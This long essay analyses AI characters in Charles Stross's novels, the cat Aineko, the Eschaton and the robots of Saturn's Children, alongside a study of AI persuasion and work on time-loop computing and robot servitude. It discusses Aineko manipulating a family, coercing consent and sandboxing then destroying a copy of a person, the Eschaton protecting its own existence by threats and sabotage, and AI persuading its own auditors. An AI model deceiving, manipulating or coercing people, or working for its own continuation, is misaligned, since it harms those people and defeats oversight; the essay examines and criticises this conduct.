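| Implanted limits that stop Manfred and Pamela from attacking it | Manfred notices them at work |
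| Recreated the dead Pamela from its own memory of her | Aineko and Pamela both say so |
| Conditioned Manfred's feelings and split up the couple | Aineko says so |
| Manipulated the emotions of the whole family | Aineko says so |
| Was conscious before the divorce and let its owners think they were upgrading it | Pamela suspects it |
| Arranged marriages, divorces and copies to breed better minds | Pamela suspects it, and Aineko partly agrees |
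| Damaged Sirhan's upbringing | Sirhan suspects it |
| Provoked Manni into killing its cat body | Manfred believes it |

Aineko's confession about the divorce is hard to assess. Aineko says it used "crude emotional conditioning" on Manfred and kept the couple apart because a contented Manfred would have been idle. But a few pages earlier, Manfred remembers conditioning himself to react to Pamela as he does. Aineko may have made him think the conditioning was his own idea, or it may be taking credit for something he did. The marriage also had ordinary problems, since Pamela worked for the tax authorities that were investigating him. Stross leaves the cause uncertain by writing that they divorced "allegedly" because their philosophies of life were irreconcilable.

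Pamela's warning to Manfred about the cat is also suspect, because the original Pamela died near Saturn and the one who warns him is the cat's reconstruction of her. The warning could be sincere and still be part of the cat's plan.

### The offer to Manfred

Aineko has received a message purportedly from the copy of Manfred who left through the router network. The sender says it knows who built the wormholes and why, and offers a shortcut to vast minds at the edge of the observable universe. Aineko suspects a trap. It wants to put a copy of Manfred in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, where he can examine the message for "a lifetime or two" of his own time. The sandbox will then release one bit, a yes or no on whether to trust the message, and Aineko will destroy the sandbox with the copy inside.

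Nobody else will do, because Manni is too young and Aineko's own model of Manfred contains information about the cat that a hostile message could extract. Removing those memories wouldn't help, because the gaps would show what Aineko was trying to hide.

Manfred objects that this condemns a version of him to death. Aineko gives two reasons why it cannot rescue the copy. If answering yes would save the copy, he would have a motive to lie, and if he could leave the sandbox, the message could smuggle an attack out with him. Aineko could remove the motive to lie by sparing the copy whatever he answers. The risk of an attack explains why the copy must stay in the sandbox, but not why Aineko must destroy it. Aineko could leave him running inside, cut off from everyone, with little strain on a mind of its size. That might be a lonely life, but the copy could at least choose whether to continue it.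 Manfred never suggests this, because he assumes that Aineko has already planned for every objection.

Manfred says yes to Aineko while Pamela is telling him to say no. He then walks away, and a copy of him bears the consequences. The copy will remember consenting, so Aineko is not quite conscripting a stranger, but the copy cannot withdraw later, unlike a volunteer in a medical trial. The lobsters feared this kind of power over copies when they refused to become open source.

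Manfred is also under pressure, because Aineko has said it will not leave until it gets what it wants. Aineko can predict which offer he will accept and arrange the conversation accordingly, so his agreement is much weaker evidence of what he would freely choose. It mockingly thanks him for permission to "copy and enslave you". Nobody asks for Pamela's consent, although Aineko describes her as Manfred's payment. Afterwards, the only sign of the copying is a status report showing that Manfred's version number has gone up by a point.

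In return, Aineko promises to leave the family alone for good. Manni then kills the cat's body with the bone blade on his third arm, and Manfred concludes that Aineko provoked Manni to give them all a sense of closure. If he is right, the death doesn't prove that the family is free of Aineko, since Aineko could do without the body. Years of silence wouldn't prove much either, because Aineko once passed for a toy and could return as something else. The family can't rely on their own feelings, which Aineko says it manipulated, and it warns them that remembering an experience doesn't mean it happened.

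Manfred and Pamela leave together just after Aineko tells them that they will be happy this time. They may always have been capable of happiness without its interference, or the promise may be more interference. The best reason to believe the promise is that Aineko says it no longer needs them, but it had already been away for a very long time when it found a new use for Manfred.

### The puppet and the narrator

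In his 2013 notes on the novel, Stross wrote that Aineko is a superintelligent AI that has learned that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy. He called the cat body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". The last chapter supports this. Aineko switches between affection and threats, decides which of its victims may love each other, insults them for resenting it and tells Pamela that she has no evidence against it. Aineko defends itself by saying that humans keep pets too. Pet owners do decide where their animals live and whether they breed, but Aineko bargains with Manfred and asks for his agreement, so it knows he can understand the terms and object to them.

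In his notes, Stross also calls Aineko the book's narrative perspective, but the evidence for this is mixed. The narrator opens the last chapter by saying how long it has been since the previous visit to "the Macx dynasty", then asks, "I wonder who we'll find here?" This sounds like someone who visits the family occasionally, as Aineko does. The narrator also describes human settlement of the brown dwarf as an infestation and calls people "canned apes", much as Aineko calls them naked apes. Aineko's detailed models of the family would explain how one narrator can report the private thoughts of so many characters. Crooked Timber's *Concluding unscientific posthuman to the singularitarian fragments* (2009) also quotes a passage that assesses Economics 2.0 "as far as the cat is concerned".

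But that last phrase also suggests that the narrator is reporting the cat's opinion from outside. The narrator claims not to know how Pamela spent her evenings after the divorce, although Aineko was in touch with her and later says that it carried her around in its head. Aineko would also know whom it would find in the last chapter, since it came looking for Manfred. None of this rules Aineko out, because a narrator can pretend to be ignorant, but a reader without Stross's notes would have little reason to conclude that the cat is the narrator.

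His reading casts doubt on the promise. After the cat's body dies, the story continues with a private conversation in which Manfred says they won't hear from Aineko again. If Aineko is narrating, it is either still watching them or making the scene up.

### Persuasion by real AI systems

Real AI systems cannot run a copy of a person, but they can already persuade people more effectively than human experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

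| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

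Aineko says much less than the AI did and relies on knowing which remark will work on a particular person. The AI sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Persuasion closely followed the total number of checkable claims in a conversation, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

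The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Aineko claims to have kept a couple apart for decades, which would take repeated influence, and the researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers gave each AI a single goal. None pursued a hidden aim for years or influenced whom participants married, so the results are not evidence that an AI could do what Aineko says it did.

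Attachment could help either a human or an AI persuade. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. In the Macx family, the trusted companion is an AI, Aineko, in whom Amber confided as a child. An AI in that position might have a friend's influence in addition to its speed.

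Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not help much. Sirhan and Rita know that the cat is an AI, and it still gets what it wants. The researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and their own participants were largely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

The researchers also worry that an AI with aims of its own could persuade the people who audit it. Aineko's sandbox has the same weakness. It limits the message to one bit of output, but the message has a lifetime or two to persuade Manfred's copy, and it only needs him to say yes.

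## The Eschaton, an AI that forbids time travel

Aineko interferes in almost everything one family does. The Eschaton, the superhuman AI of *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise*, could interfere anywhere in human space but cares only about preventing time travel. It appears on Earth in the twenty-first century, shortly after the population passes ten billion, and nine-tenths of those people vanish in a day. It leaves a short message on the computer networks and on monuments around the inner solar system, saying that it is not a god, is descended from humans and exists in their future. It gives only one law: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

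A causality violation is an effect that comes before its cause. The Eschaton's historic light cone contains every event that could have influenced it through a signal no faster than light.

### How a fast message becomes a time machine

The Eschaton needs its law because ships in these novels travel faster than light. According to special relativity, observers in motion relative to each other disagree about when distant events happen. If one observer says that an event happened at time t and distance x, another who is moving at speed v in that direction puts it at

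t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The disagreement has nothing to do with how long it takes to see distant events, because both observers have already allowed for that.

Suppose Earth sends a message that covers 10 light years in 2 years, five times the speed of light. A ship is moving away from Earth in the same direction at half the speed of light, so γ is about 1.155 and vx/c² is 5 years. The crew calculate the arrival time as 1.155 × (2 − 5), or about −3.5 years, which means that in their frame the message arrives about three and a half years before Earth sends it. This cannot happen with a signal travelling no faster than light, because it never gets far enough for vx/c² to exceed t.

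A disagreement about the order of events causes no problem until the ship replies. In relativity, the crew's point of view is as valid as Earth's, so if Earth can send messages at five times the speed of light by its own clocks, the ship can do the same by its clocks. Suppose the ship is 10 light years away when the message arrives, and the crew answer at once.

| Event | Years by Earth's reckoning | Years by the ship's reckoning |
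|---|---|---|
| Earth sends the message | 0 | 0 |
| The ship receives it and replies | 2 | −3.5 |
| Earth receives the reply | −1.3 | −1.5 |

The reply reaches Earth sixteen months before Earth sends the message. Earth could then decide not to send it, leaving the crew with nothing to answer. With signals this fast, a reply can arrive before the original message is sent if the ship is moving at more than about 38% of the speed of light. With instantaneous signals, this can happen with a ship moving at any speed. The novels also have instantaneous signals, sent through "causal channels" made from pairs of entangled particles, although real entanglement cannot carry a message.

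A novelist can avoid time loops by making every faster-than-light device work relative to one master clock. No reply could then arrive before the original message was sent, but the novelist would have to give up the principle that one steadily moving observer's clock is as good as another's. Stross instead keeps the loops physically possible and has the Eschaton prevent them.

In the discussion hosted by Lebkowsky, Stross described the Eschaton as a way to reconcile faster-than-light travel with "general relativity's requirement that causality not be violated". General relativity has no such requirement. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations that describes a rotating universe in which a traveller could visit their own past. Physicists who want to rule out time travel need a reason beyond general relativity.

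### Hawking's conjecture

Stephen Hawking's 1992 paper "Chronology Protection Conjecture" proposed a reason why time machines might be impossible. Even empty space contains fluctuating quantum fields. If somebody bent spacetime until a path almost met its own past, a fluctuation could travel around that path repeatedly, adding to itself each time. Hawking argued that the energy would grow without limit and that this would probably stop the time machine from forming. He joked that a Chronology Protection Agency "makes the universe safe for historians", and he counted the absence of tourists from the future as evidence for the conjecture.

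Physicists have not settled whether time travel is possible. In 1997, Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald proved that Hawking's approximation, which combines quantum matter with classical gravity, breaks down on the boundary where time travel would begin. Finding out what happens there will probably take a quantum theory of gravity.

The Eschaton prevents time travel less reliably than a law of physics would. A physical law would apply to everyone and need neither evidence nor punishment, but the Eschaton can miss an offence. It also exempts itself, having sent the people who vanished from Earth through wormholes that took them back one year in time for every light year they travelled. The absence of tourists from the future cannot show whether a universe is protected by physical law or by policing, because effective policing would also keep them away.

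The wormholes send people back one year for each light year they travel, so a colony 1,000 light years away begins 1,000 years before its founders leave Earth. A radio message from its first day would reach Earth on the day they left. Nothing the colonists do can affect the Eschaton's origin as long as their signals travel no faster than light, but with a faster-than-light ship they could reach medieval Earth. By scattering people this way, the Eschaton made its law against time travel much more necessary. Stross set it up this way because he wanted a variety of human societies spread across a large volume of space, and the early start gives them centuries to grow apart.

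The Eschaton enforces cause and effect, but it lets ships travel faster than light, which they do routinely in these novels. An early publisher's blurb, which Broderick (2002) passed on to a mailing list in *Stross's post-Singularity novels*, is therefore wrong about relativity when it describes the Eschaton as maintaining "the laws of relativity and cause-and-effect with an iron fist".

### What the Eschaton has to lose

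Anyone who could change the history in which the Eschaton arose could stop people from inventing the computers it came from. At Boundary's Edge's *book review singularity sky iron sunrise by charles stross* (2026) describes the Eschaton as humanity's future reaching back "to make sure no one aborts its existence".

This motive explains why one law is enough. Wars, famines and dictatorships after the Eschaton's birth, however terrible, cannot prevent it, and only someone who reaches back to a time before it can.

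The law also protects a monopoly. In *Singularity Sky*, artificial intelligence overtakes people with the help of computers that send information into their own past. Hans Moravec, the author of *Mind Children*, described such machines in a 1991 essay, "Time Travel and Computing". Suppose a computer has to find a factor of an enormous number N:

1. It receives a candidate from its own future.
2. It checks whether the candidate divides N, which takes very little time.
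3. If the candidate works, the computer sends the same number back. If it fails, the computer sends back the next candidate instead.

In a consistent history, the computer must send the same number it receives. It would change a wrong candidate, so the number that arrives must be a factor. The computer does one division instead of searching through the alternatives.

If N is prime, no candidate works and the machine produces a contradiction, like a traveller who kills his own grandfather. The physicist David Deutsch suggested in 1991 that probabilities would resolve such contradictions. The traveller is born with probability one half, so he kills his grandfather with probability one half, which in turn makes his chance of being born one half.

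In "Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent" (2009), Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved that, under Deutsch's rule, a computer with a time loop could quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. An ordinary computer could solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They include finding the winning strategy in games such as Hex on boards of any size. A quantum computer with a time loop would do no better than a classical one. In 2016, Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and Giulio Gueltrini showed that with no limit on the size of the loop, a computer could tell whether any program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do.

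These results depend on Deutsch's rule, and Charles Bennett and colleagues objected in 2009 that proofs about one fixed problem do not carry over to a computer whose problem arrives at random. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different rule, which discards the contradictory histories and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It probably gives a computer less power, but would still let it quickly solve factoring and many harder problems. A government that built a time machine just to win a war would also have the technology that produced the Eschaton.

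This is hard to reconcile with the Eschaton's fear for its own past. Moravec's computer works because history must be consistent. But if history must be consistent, nobody could prevent the Eschaton, since it already exists, and its law would be pointless. If people can edit the past, the Eschaton has good reason to worry, but then nothing obvious forces the computer to give the right answer.

One solution is to suppose that history keeps changing until it reaches a version that nobody changes again. The science fiction writer Larry Niven argued in 1971 that this process would end with a universe in which nobody ever invents a time machine. It could also end with one in which somebody invents a time machine and then stops everyone else from using theirs. The Eschaton would then be what remained after many earlier histories had been changed, and a loop computer would reach its answer in the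 same way. This is a guess about the setting, but it fits Stross's remark to Lebkowsky's readers that the plot relies on "a very strongly anthropic force".

### The fleet that arrives late

*Singularity Sky* shows how the Eschaton's law affects the New Republic, a monarchy whose founders came mostly from eastern Europe. Many of them remembered the upheaval after communism fell. The Eschaton had left them machines that could make almost anything from a design, but the winners of a civil war destroyed the last of these. The winners also held most technology at about the level of the 1890s so that everybody would have a fixed place in society. Stross called the book a critique of conservatism, by which he meant the belief that most people exist to be led by their betters.

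Then the Festival arrives at Rochard's World, a New Republic colony. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, calls it "an alien or posthuman civilization of uploaded minds". The Festival drops telephones from orbit and offers anyone who picks one up whatever they want in return for something it has not heard before. Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, trades a political tract for a machine that can make anything. Scarcity ends within days, and the government falls apart soon after. Rubenstein's revolution becomes irrelevant too, because people with unlimited wealth have no use for a revolutionary committee.

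The Eschaton does nothing about any of this. It acts only because of how the navy plans to recapture the colony, which is 40 light years from the capital. The admirals intend to jump about four thousand years into the future and then loop back to reach Rochard's World before the enemy has settled in. The Kara.Reviews review of *Singularity Sky* calls this "a causality violation gambit".

Stross based the expedition on the Russian Baltic Fleet, which sailed 18,000 miles in 1904 and 1905 to fight Japan and lost most of its ships at Tsushima. Stross's admiral has dementia and believes he is pregnant with an elephant.

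Rachel Mansour, an undercover agent for the United Nations, worries less about the Festival than about how the Eschaton might punish the navy's plan. It has answered earlier violations with asteroid strikes and exploding stars. A supernova would force the neighbouring planets to evacuate, even if they had no part in the crime. Mansour recruits Martin Springfield, an engineer the navy has hired to upgrade its engines, to watch for signs of time travel.

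Martin is already working for the Eschaton. For ten years he has earned extra money from a contact he knows as Herman, who wants him to sabotage the loop just enough to make it look impractical. Martin adds a 16-microsecond error to the engine software. The fleet makes its long detour through the future but still arrives too late to gain anything. The Festival's automated guards then release self-replicating machines that eat the ships. Strange Horizons points out that Stross modelled the fleet on those of classic space opera, so its defeat is also a joke about the genre.

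The Eschaton does not have to punish anyone, because its threat has already persuaded the United Nations to send an agent, and the sabotage spares the New Republic's planets. It also does not interfere when most people on Rochard's World later drift back to their old way of life. Stross told Lebkowsky's readers that they did so because the new technology was unreliable and could kill anyone who misused it.

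### The star it fails to save

*Iron Sunrise* begins when somebody uses a forbidden weapon on the sun of Moscow, a peaceful planet, and the Eschaton does not stop it in time. The weapon ages the star's core until it turns to iron, which cannot release energy by fusion, so the star collapses and explodes, killing everyone on the planet. Wednesday, a teenager living on a distant station, has time to escape because the blast takes years to arrive.

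Moscow's automatic defences have already launched a counterattack against New Dresden, the planet its government would have suspected. Only Moscow's surviving ambassadors can call off the attack, and somebody is murdering them. Rachel and Martin try to keep the rest alive.

The ReMastered are behind both the explosion and the murders. Stross described them to Lebkowsky's readers as Nietzschean "space nazi types". They upload the minds of the people they kill and store them for an "unborn god" they mean to create. In *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross* (2007), the blogger elfs describes this god as a being "who may or may not exist somewhere down the timeline".

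That uncertainty makes the ReMastered a more serious threat than the New Republic. The New Republic's admirals wanted a tactical advantage and would happily have left the Eschaton alone, but the ReMastered want to replace it with their own god. That god would have the same interest in protecting its own past, and if that past doesn't include the Eschaton, the two cannot exist in the same history.

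The destruction of Moscow also shows how little the Eschaton can see, since it needs a teenager, Wednesday, to search the station for evidence. Herman has been secretly talking to her since her childhood, and he sends her on the search before the evacuation. She finds evidence that the ReMastered want back, and they later murder her family while looking for it.

### Why it hires people

The Eschaton can blow up stars, yet it relies on a freelance engineer and a teenager. The simplest explanation is that human agents can act more precisely. Blowing up a sun to stop a few admirals would kill billions of people, but Martin only has to change one number in a program. He can also get aboard the flagship and examine its engines.

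Sabotage also has the advantage of hiding the offence. If the Eschaton destroyed the New Republic, every other government would learn that the plan had been dangerous enough to worry it, and some might try the same thing more secretly. If the fleet loops through four thousand years and still arrives late, they have little reason to try the same plan.

The Eschaton should strike more readily when a mistaken strike would do less harm. Suppose it thinks a weapons programme has a probability p of erasing it, and it places a value L on its own existence and a value C on the planet it would destroy. It should strike whenever pL is greater than C. If it values itself a million times as highly as the planet, any probability above one in a million is enough. Sabotage does much less damage, which makes C very small, so the Eschaton can act on a weak suspicion without killing anyone.

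But the people it uses take the risks. Martin agreed to work for pay, but he nearly dies after a secret policeman has him arrested. Wednesday knew Herman as a friend long before she could understand what he was asking of her, much as Amber trusted Aineko. Herman may well be fond of Wednesday, but he exposed her family to killers.

### One law and no other government

The Eschaton is close to a singleton, the supreme agent that Bostrom proposed as a curb on competition. In "What Is a Singleton?" (2006), he says such an agent's main powers are to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It does not have to be a tyrant, or even a machine, since a democratic world government with these powers would count.

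The Eschaton is unusual because it barely uses the second power. After it removes most of Earth's population, about fifteen thousand small political units replace the old countries. Only nine hundred of them belong to the United Nations, which has grown out of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets technical standards. A reviewer on Goodreads says that the Eschaton ignores human affairs as long as nobody "messes around with time travel tech". Under this rule, the New Republic can censor its people and the ReMastered can conquer planets.

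Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems such as arms races, and time travel would produce an especially bad arms race. The first government to develop it could erase its rivals before they existed, so every government would have a reason to hurry. A treaty would help little, because one successful violator could erase both the treaty and its signatories. The Eschaton prevents this race while restricting freedom only slightly, since hardly anyone needs time travel in daily life.

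The ban also protects people, although the Eschaton did not make it for their sake. A change in the past could prevent the birth of everyone now alive, which is a much better reason to obey the law than the Eschaton's wish to survive. But a survivor of Moscow might gladly risk the present to send a warning back. The Eschaton forbids this rescue and does not carry it out itself.

None of this justifies the punishment. An asteroid or a supernova kills children and political prisoners along with the officials who approved the weapon. *Iron Sunrise* shows how such a deterrent can go wrong, because Moscow's missiles are heading for a planet that did not attack Moscow. Unlike the missiles, the Eschaton can investigate before it acts, but nobody can check its findings or appeal against them.

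The Eschaton meets some of the standards people expect of a lawmaker. Its law is short and public, and people know about it before they can break it. However, they had no say in making it, and the Eschaton moved nine billion of them to other planets without asking. It says it is not their god, but it still claims a god's power to punish and gives them no reason to accept its authority. It is also exempt from its own law, since its wormholes run backwards in time.

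Bostrom admits that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. People can outlive a bad king or vote out a bad government, but the Eschaton already exists in their future, and the surest way to remove it is time travel, which it forbids. A successor could easily be worse, as the ReMastered's god would be. If history keeps changing until it is stable, the process favours whichever mind best defends its own past, kind or not, so humans in these novels are lucky that the Eschaton mostly leaves them alone.

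The Eschaton is easier to defend as a policeman than as a ruler, because somebody has to stop time travel in a universe where one successful attempt could erase everyone. The sabotage in *Singularity Sky* shows that the Eschaton can do this without massacring anyone, which makes its supernovae harder to excuse.

### Why there is no third book

*Iron Sunrise* looks like the middle of a series. In 2007, elfs thought Stross was preparing for a long war between the Eschaton and its unborn rival, but Stross never wrote it. In September 2010 he explained on his blog that mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the setting "broken". He discussed this again in his 2013 notes on the novel, which the review *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013) recommends for their account of how he had "painted himself into a corner".

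The rival god is probably a large part of the problem. While the Eschaton had no equal, Stross could keep it in the background and write about Martin and Rachel. A war between two minds that can both change the past would be very hard to narrate from a human point of view, because either side could undo events the reader had already seen. Stross had also lost patience with faster-than-light travel, which appears in *Neptune's Brood* only as a confidence trick.

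The unwritten third novel had the working title *Space Pirates of KPMG*, after the accounting firm. Ten years after *Singularity Sky*, the disruption from Rochard's World has spread through the whole New Republic, and the navy can no longer pay its crews. Some crews mutiny and turn to violent piracy. This annoys the established pirates, who prefer to board a ship, audit its cargo and profit by trading on what they learn before the ship reaches port.

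## Saturn's Children: robot society after human extinction

In Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008), humans are extinct and robots live under the laws they left behind, a reversal of the Eschaton novels, where people live under one law made by a machine. The robots have settled the solar system from Mercury to Eris, a dwarf planet beyond Pluto. Human law still treats them as property, and the richest robots own most of the others.

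In *Saturn's Children*, humans died out without a war, and the robots aren't sure why. SelfAwarePatterns' *After human extinction a robot civilization* (2014) takes the novel to imply that people left all the work to machines, withdrew into private pleasures and gradually stopped having children. But MacLeod's *Thank God it's Friday* (2009) points out that almost all other complex life has died out too, which a falling human birth rate can't explain.

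Stross had a practical reason for removing humans. While planning the novel, he wrote a blog post on how unlikely space travel was. He told Locus in 2008 that human beings make space colonisation impossible. Robots don't need oxygen and can put up with a journey of many years.

The robots that inherit the solar system in *Saturn's Children* have minds much like those of the humans before them, and are not weakly godlike. Stross (2009), in *Response, Part 2*, described their minds as copies of the human kind and said that the novel's universe firmly rules out a singularity. In *Accelerando*, by contrast, humans lose the solar system to minds they can't understand.

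### Raised like children, built to obey

According to Kara.Reviews' review of *Saturn's Children*, human engineers never learned to write a mind from scratch, so they modelled machines on the human brain and trained them in real time, much as parents bring up a child. They could then copy the trained mind. The narrator, Freya Nakamichi-47, is a copy of a robot called Rhea, and she regards the other copies as her sisters.

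This method produces servants with human feelings, whether or not their work requires them. Even the cleaning robots on Venus sway to jazz in the evenings. Because such robots might not want to serve, their makers added a reflex that forces them to obey humans.

The reflex doesn't make robots obey one another, so a robot who wants to command others fits them with an override chip, or slave controller. Robots with these chips are called arbeiters, after the German for "workers", and their owners aristos. Arbeiters on Freya's floating city sleep in racks stacked six high.

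Each robot also has a soul chip in the back of the skull, which records its experiences. When one of Rhea's copies dies, the survivors retrieve her chip and send it around the family, so that each sister can relive the dead one's memories, including her death. This hurts, but it teaches them to recognise when someone is trying to kill them. On Venus, Freya senses danger from a bored aristo partly because she remembers a sister's murder on the moon.

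Aristos use the chips too. Freya accidentally pulls the head off an aristo's bodyguard, Stone, who has more than two thousand siblings ready to take up a feud for him. She digs out his chip and throws it off the balcony. He can replace it, but a new chip takes months to absorb older experiences, and until then he can't share the memory of what she did.

### Owning a robot through a company

Human law lets companies own property but treats robots as property. A free robot therefore belongs to a shell company that she controls, much as Amber does in *Accelerando*. But anyone who buys the company, or seizes it for debt, gets the robot with it. Aristos collect other people's companies and put chips in the robots they acquire. No human is left to repeal the law, and the aristos, its main beneficiaries, have no reason to want it changed.

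The economist Brad DeLong (2009), in *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*, suggests that the aristos do to robot law what American courts did to the Fourteenth Amendment. Adopted after the Civil War, the amendment promised every "person" due process and equal protection, mainly to protect former slaves, and the courts then counted corporations as persons. On his reading, robots must obey persons, and "persons" now means companies that other robots own. Stross replied that he hadn't known about the amendment and would have made more of the irony if he had.

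DeLong's parallel explains how aristos own robots better than it explains why the robots obey. A company gives an aristo the legal right to a robot, but the aristo still needs an override chip to make the robot comply. The chip would be unnecessary if an order from a company could trigger the robot's reflex to obey.

Freya has no chip, but she is poor. One of Rhea's rules is never to leave a sister in bondage, and keeping it has cost the family dearly. Freya is saving for the cheapest passage from Venus to the moon, which costs at least 200 Reals, and expects to need another six years. At that rate, a cheap berth to Eris, which costs tens of thousands, would take her at least three centuries. When she tells the aristos that she is a free woman, their leader replies, "That can be fixed." She considers indenturing herself to escape the aristo she has offended.

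### Freya's lost purpose

Rhea's makers designed her line to love and have sex with humans. The novel opens on the two hundredth anniversary of human extinction and Freya's 139th birthday, so she was first switched on 61 years after humans died out. Reviews and interviews often give other dates. Gizmodo's *A Sexbot on the Run in a Posthuman Solar System* puts the extinction 300 years before the story, and Stross told Locus that Freya left the production line a year after the last man died.

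Freya spends the anniversary drunk on battery acid, sitting on a balcony thirty kilometres above the ground and thinking about jumping. She knows that her sisters decline in stages, becoming nostalgic, then losing their sense of purpose, and finally becoming obsessive. Nobody told them what to do if humans disappeared, so they go on wanting humans.

Freya has a harder time than most robots finding a substitute for humans. She is the size and shape of a human, and fashionable robots, who are half her height, call her a freak. She has sex with other robots, including a spaceship and a hotel, but still pines for humans. She is much more susceptible to a robot gigolo designed for the same trade as she was. Her desire evidently responds to a certain look and manner, which a machine can have. A designer who tried to make a robot love humans might make it love anything sufficiently like a human.

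Robot society has a similar problem. MacLeod describes the robots as loyally building the future in space that their dead makers dreamed of, driven by impulses they inherited without understanding. This goal is easier to live with than Freya's goal of being loved by humans, because robots can build a city on Mercury without any humans.

### Why a living human would be a weapon

The aristos have human-derived minds, so they have the obedience reflex too. A living human could order an aristo to hand over her companies, and with them her slaves, and she would have to obey. Whoever controlled the human could conquer the solar system by telling the human what orders to give.

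A robot who owned a human would also have to obey that human. One solution is to grow the human from an embryo and decide what the child learns, because robots can't disobey an order but can influence which orders a human thinks of giving. The child would be a prisoner, and Freya's family, which was built to please humans, would be well suited to guarding the child.

To prevent this, the Pink Police suppress biological life. Robots call animal tissue "pink goo", by analogy with grey goo, the runaway self-replicating machines of older science fiction. The ban covers even stray cells because the police would have to obey any human old enough to give them orders.

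Freya gets involved when she takes a job with Jeeves, a firm of robot butlers, to carry a biological sample from Mercury to Mars. The sample is hidden in a statuette of a black bird, a joke about *The Maltese Falcon*. The trail eventually leads to Eris, where hidden laboratories work on reviving extinct life and rival aristos want a human. *Review of Saturn's Children*, a reader's review, describes the danger as the re-enslavement of every android.

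The Pink Police keep robots free of human masters, but they also protect the aristos' position. A human could order every aristo to surrender her slaves, but could just as easily order her to free them. The arbeiters might think a human worth the risk, though they would then depend on the goodwill of whoever had raised the human. Even a kind human would be dangerous to live with, because a thoughtless remark could be an order.

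### Asimov's laws and Heinlein's courier

Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround" (1942), and Stross places them at the front of his novel:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

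*Saturn's Children* explores what Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics mean when there are no humans left to obey (Bernstein, 2009). Robots can no longer break the First or Second Law, so only the Third, self-preservation, still constrains them. The laws also don't cover how robots should treat each other, so an aristo can own thousands of slaves without violating any of them. If a human returned, the first two laws would apply again at once and outrank the third.

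Asimov saw that the laws depend on who counts as human. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria attack visitors because their makers taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human. The same book adds a "Zeroth Law", which puts the welfare of humanity as a whole above that of any individual. Robots who followed it might feel bound to bring humans back, which Stross's robots have a police force to prevent.

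The plot follows Robert Heinlein's *Friday* (1982), whose heroine is also a courier with cargo hidden in her body. Friday is genetically engineered, and bigots deny that she is human. MacLeod thinks Freya's problem is harder to solve. Friday needs to find somewhere she belongs, while Freya loves a species that has died out.

Stross chose Heinlein as a model partly for commercial reasons. His publishers doubted they could sell *Halting State*, a police novel in the second person, and accepted it on condition that he also wrote a bankable space opera. Most tributes imitate Heinlein's 1950s novels for teenagers. Stross (2008), in *In Their Own Words*, said he preferred the later period, when Heinlein was attempting more complex themes, and had tried to imagine what Heinlein would write at 57 in the age of the internet and manga. He called the result an adventure, a romance and "a cautionary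 tale" that didn't take itself too seriously.

The heroine began as a joke about Robert Heinlein's late novels. A book in their style needed a redhead whose nipples go "spung", so Stross decided that the noise came from a faulty pressure valve in a sex robot. He then wondered what would trouble such a robot, and realised it would be having no humans to sleep with. In GamesRadar's *Exclusive Charles Stross talks Halting State*, he said the themes of *Saturn's Children* were autonomy, interdependence and the loss of love.

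As another joke, Stross took the title from a book by a British libertarian, evidently *Saturn's Children* (1995), in which the Conservative politician Alan Duncan and Dominic Hobson attack the state. He said his own setting might at first look like a libertarian utopia, with inhabitants engineered to suit it. The novel has very little government to interfere with property, which includes most of its people.

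### Is it wrong to make willing servants?

The American philosopher Steve Petersen defended making willing robot servants in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2012). He assumes the robots are full persons and asks what is wrong with building one who loves doing laundry. He argues that slavery forces people to work against their will, but this robot would rather do laundry than anything else. Changing a pianist's mind so that she wanted only to do laundry would wrong her, but a robot built with that desire never had another life to lose. People don't choose their basic desires either. They get them from evolution and upbringing, and can still live well by satisfying them.

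In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with the moral status of a person should be able to recognise its own worth and have a real chance to explore and change its values. One of their examples is a conscious probe that joyfully dives into the sun to collect some minor scientific data. The probe doesn't suffer and gets what it wants, but its makers designed it to value its life far too little.

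Makers can't excuse this by saying that the servant would otherwise not exist. In an earlier paper (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple who have a child only on the understanding that they may kill him painlessly at nine. Killing him is still murder, even though he owes them nine good years of life. People have more duties to someone they create than to a stranger.

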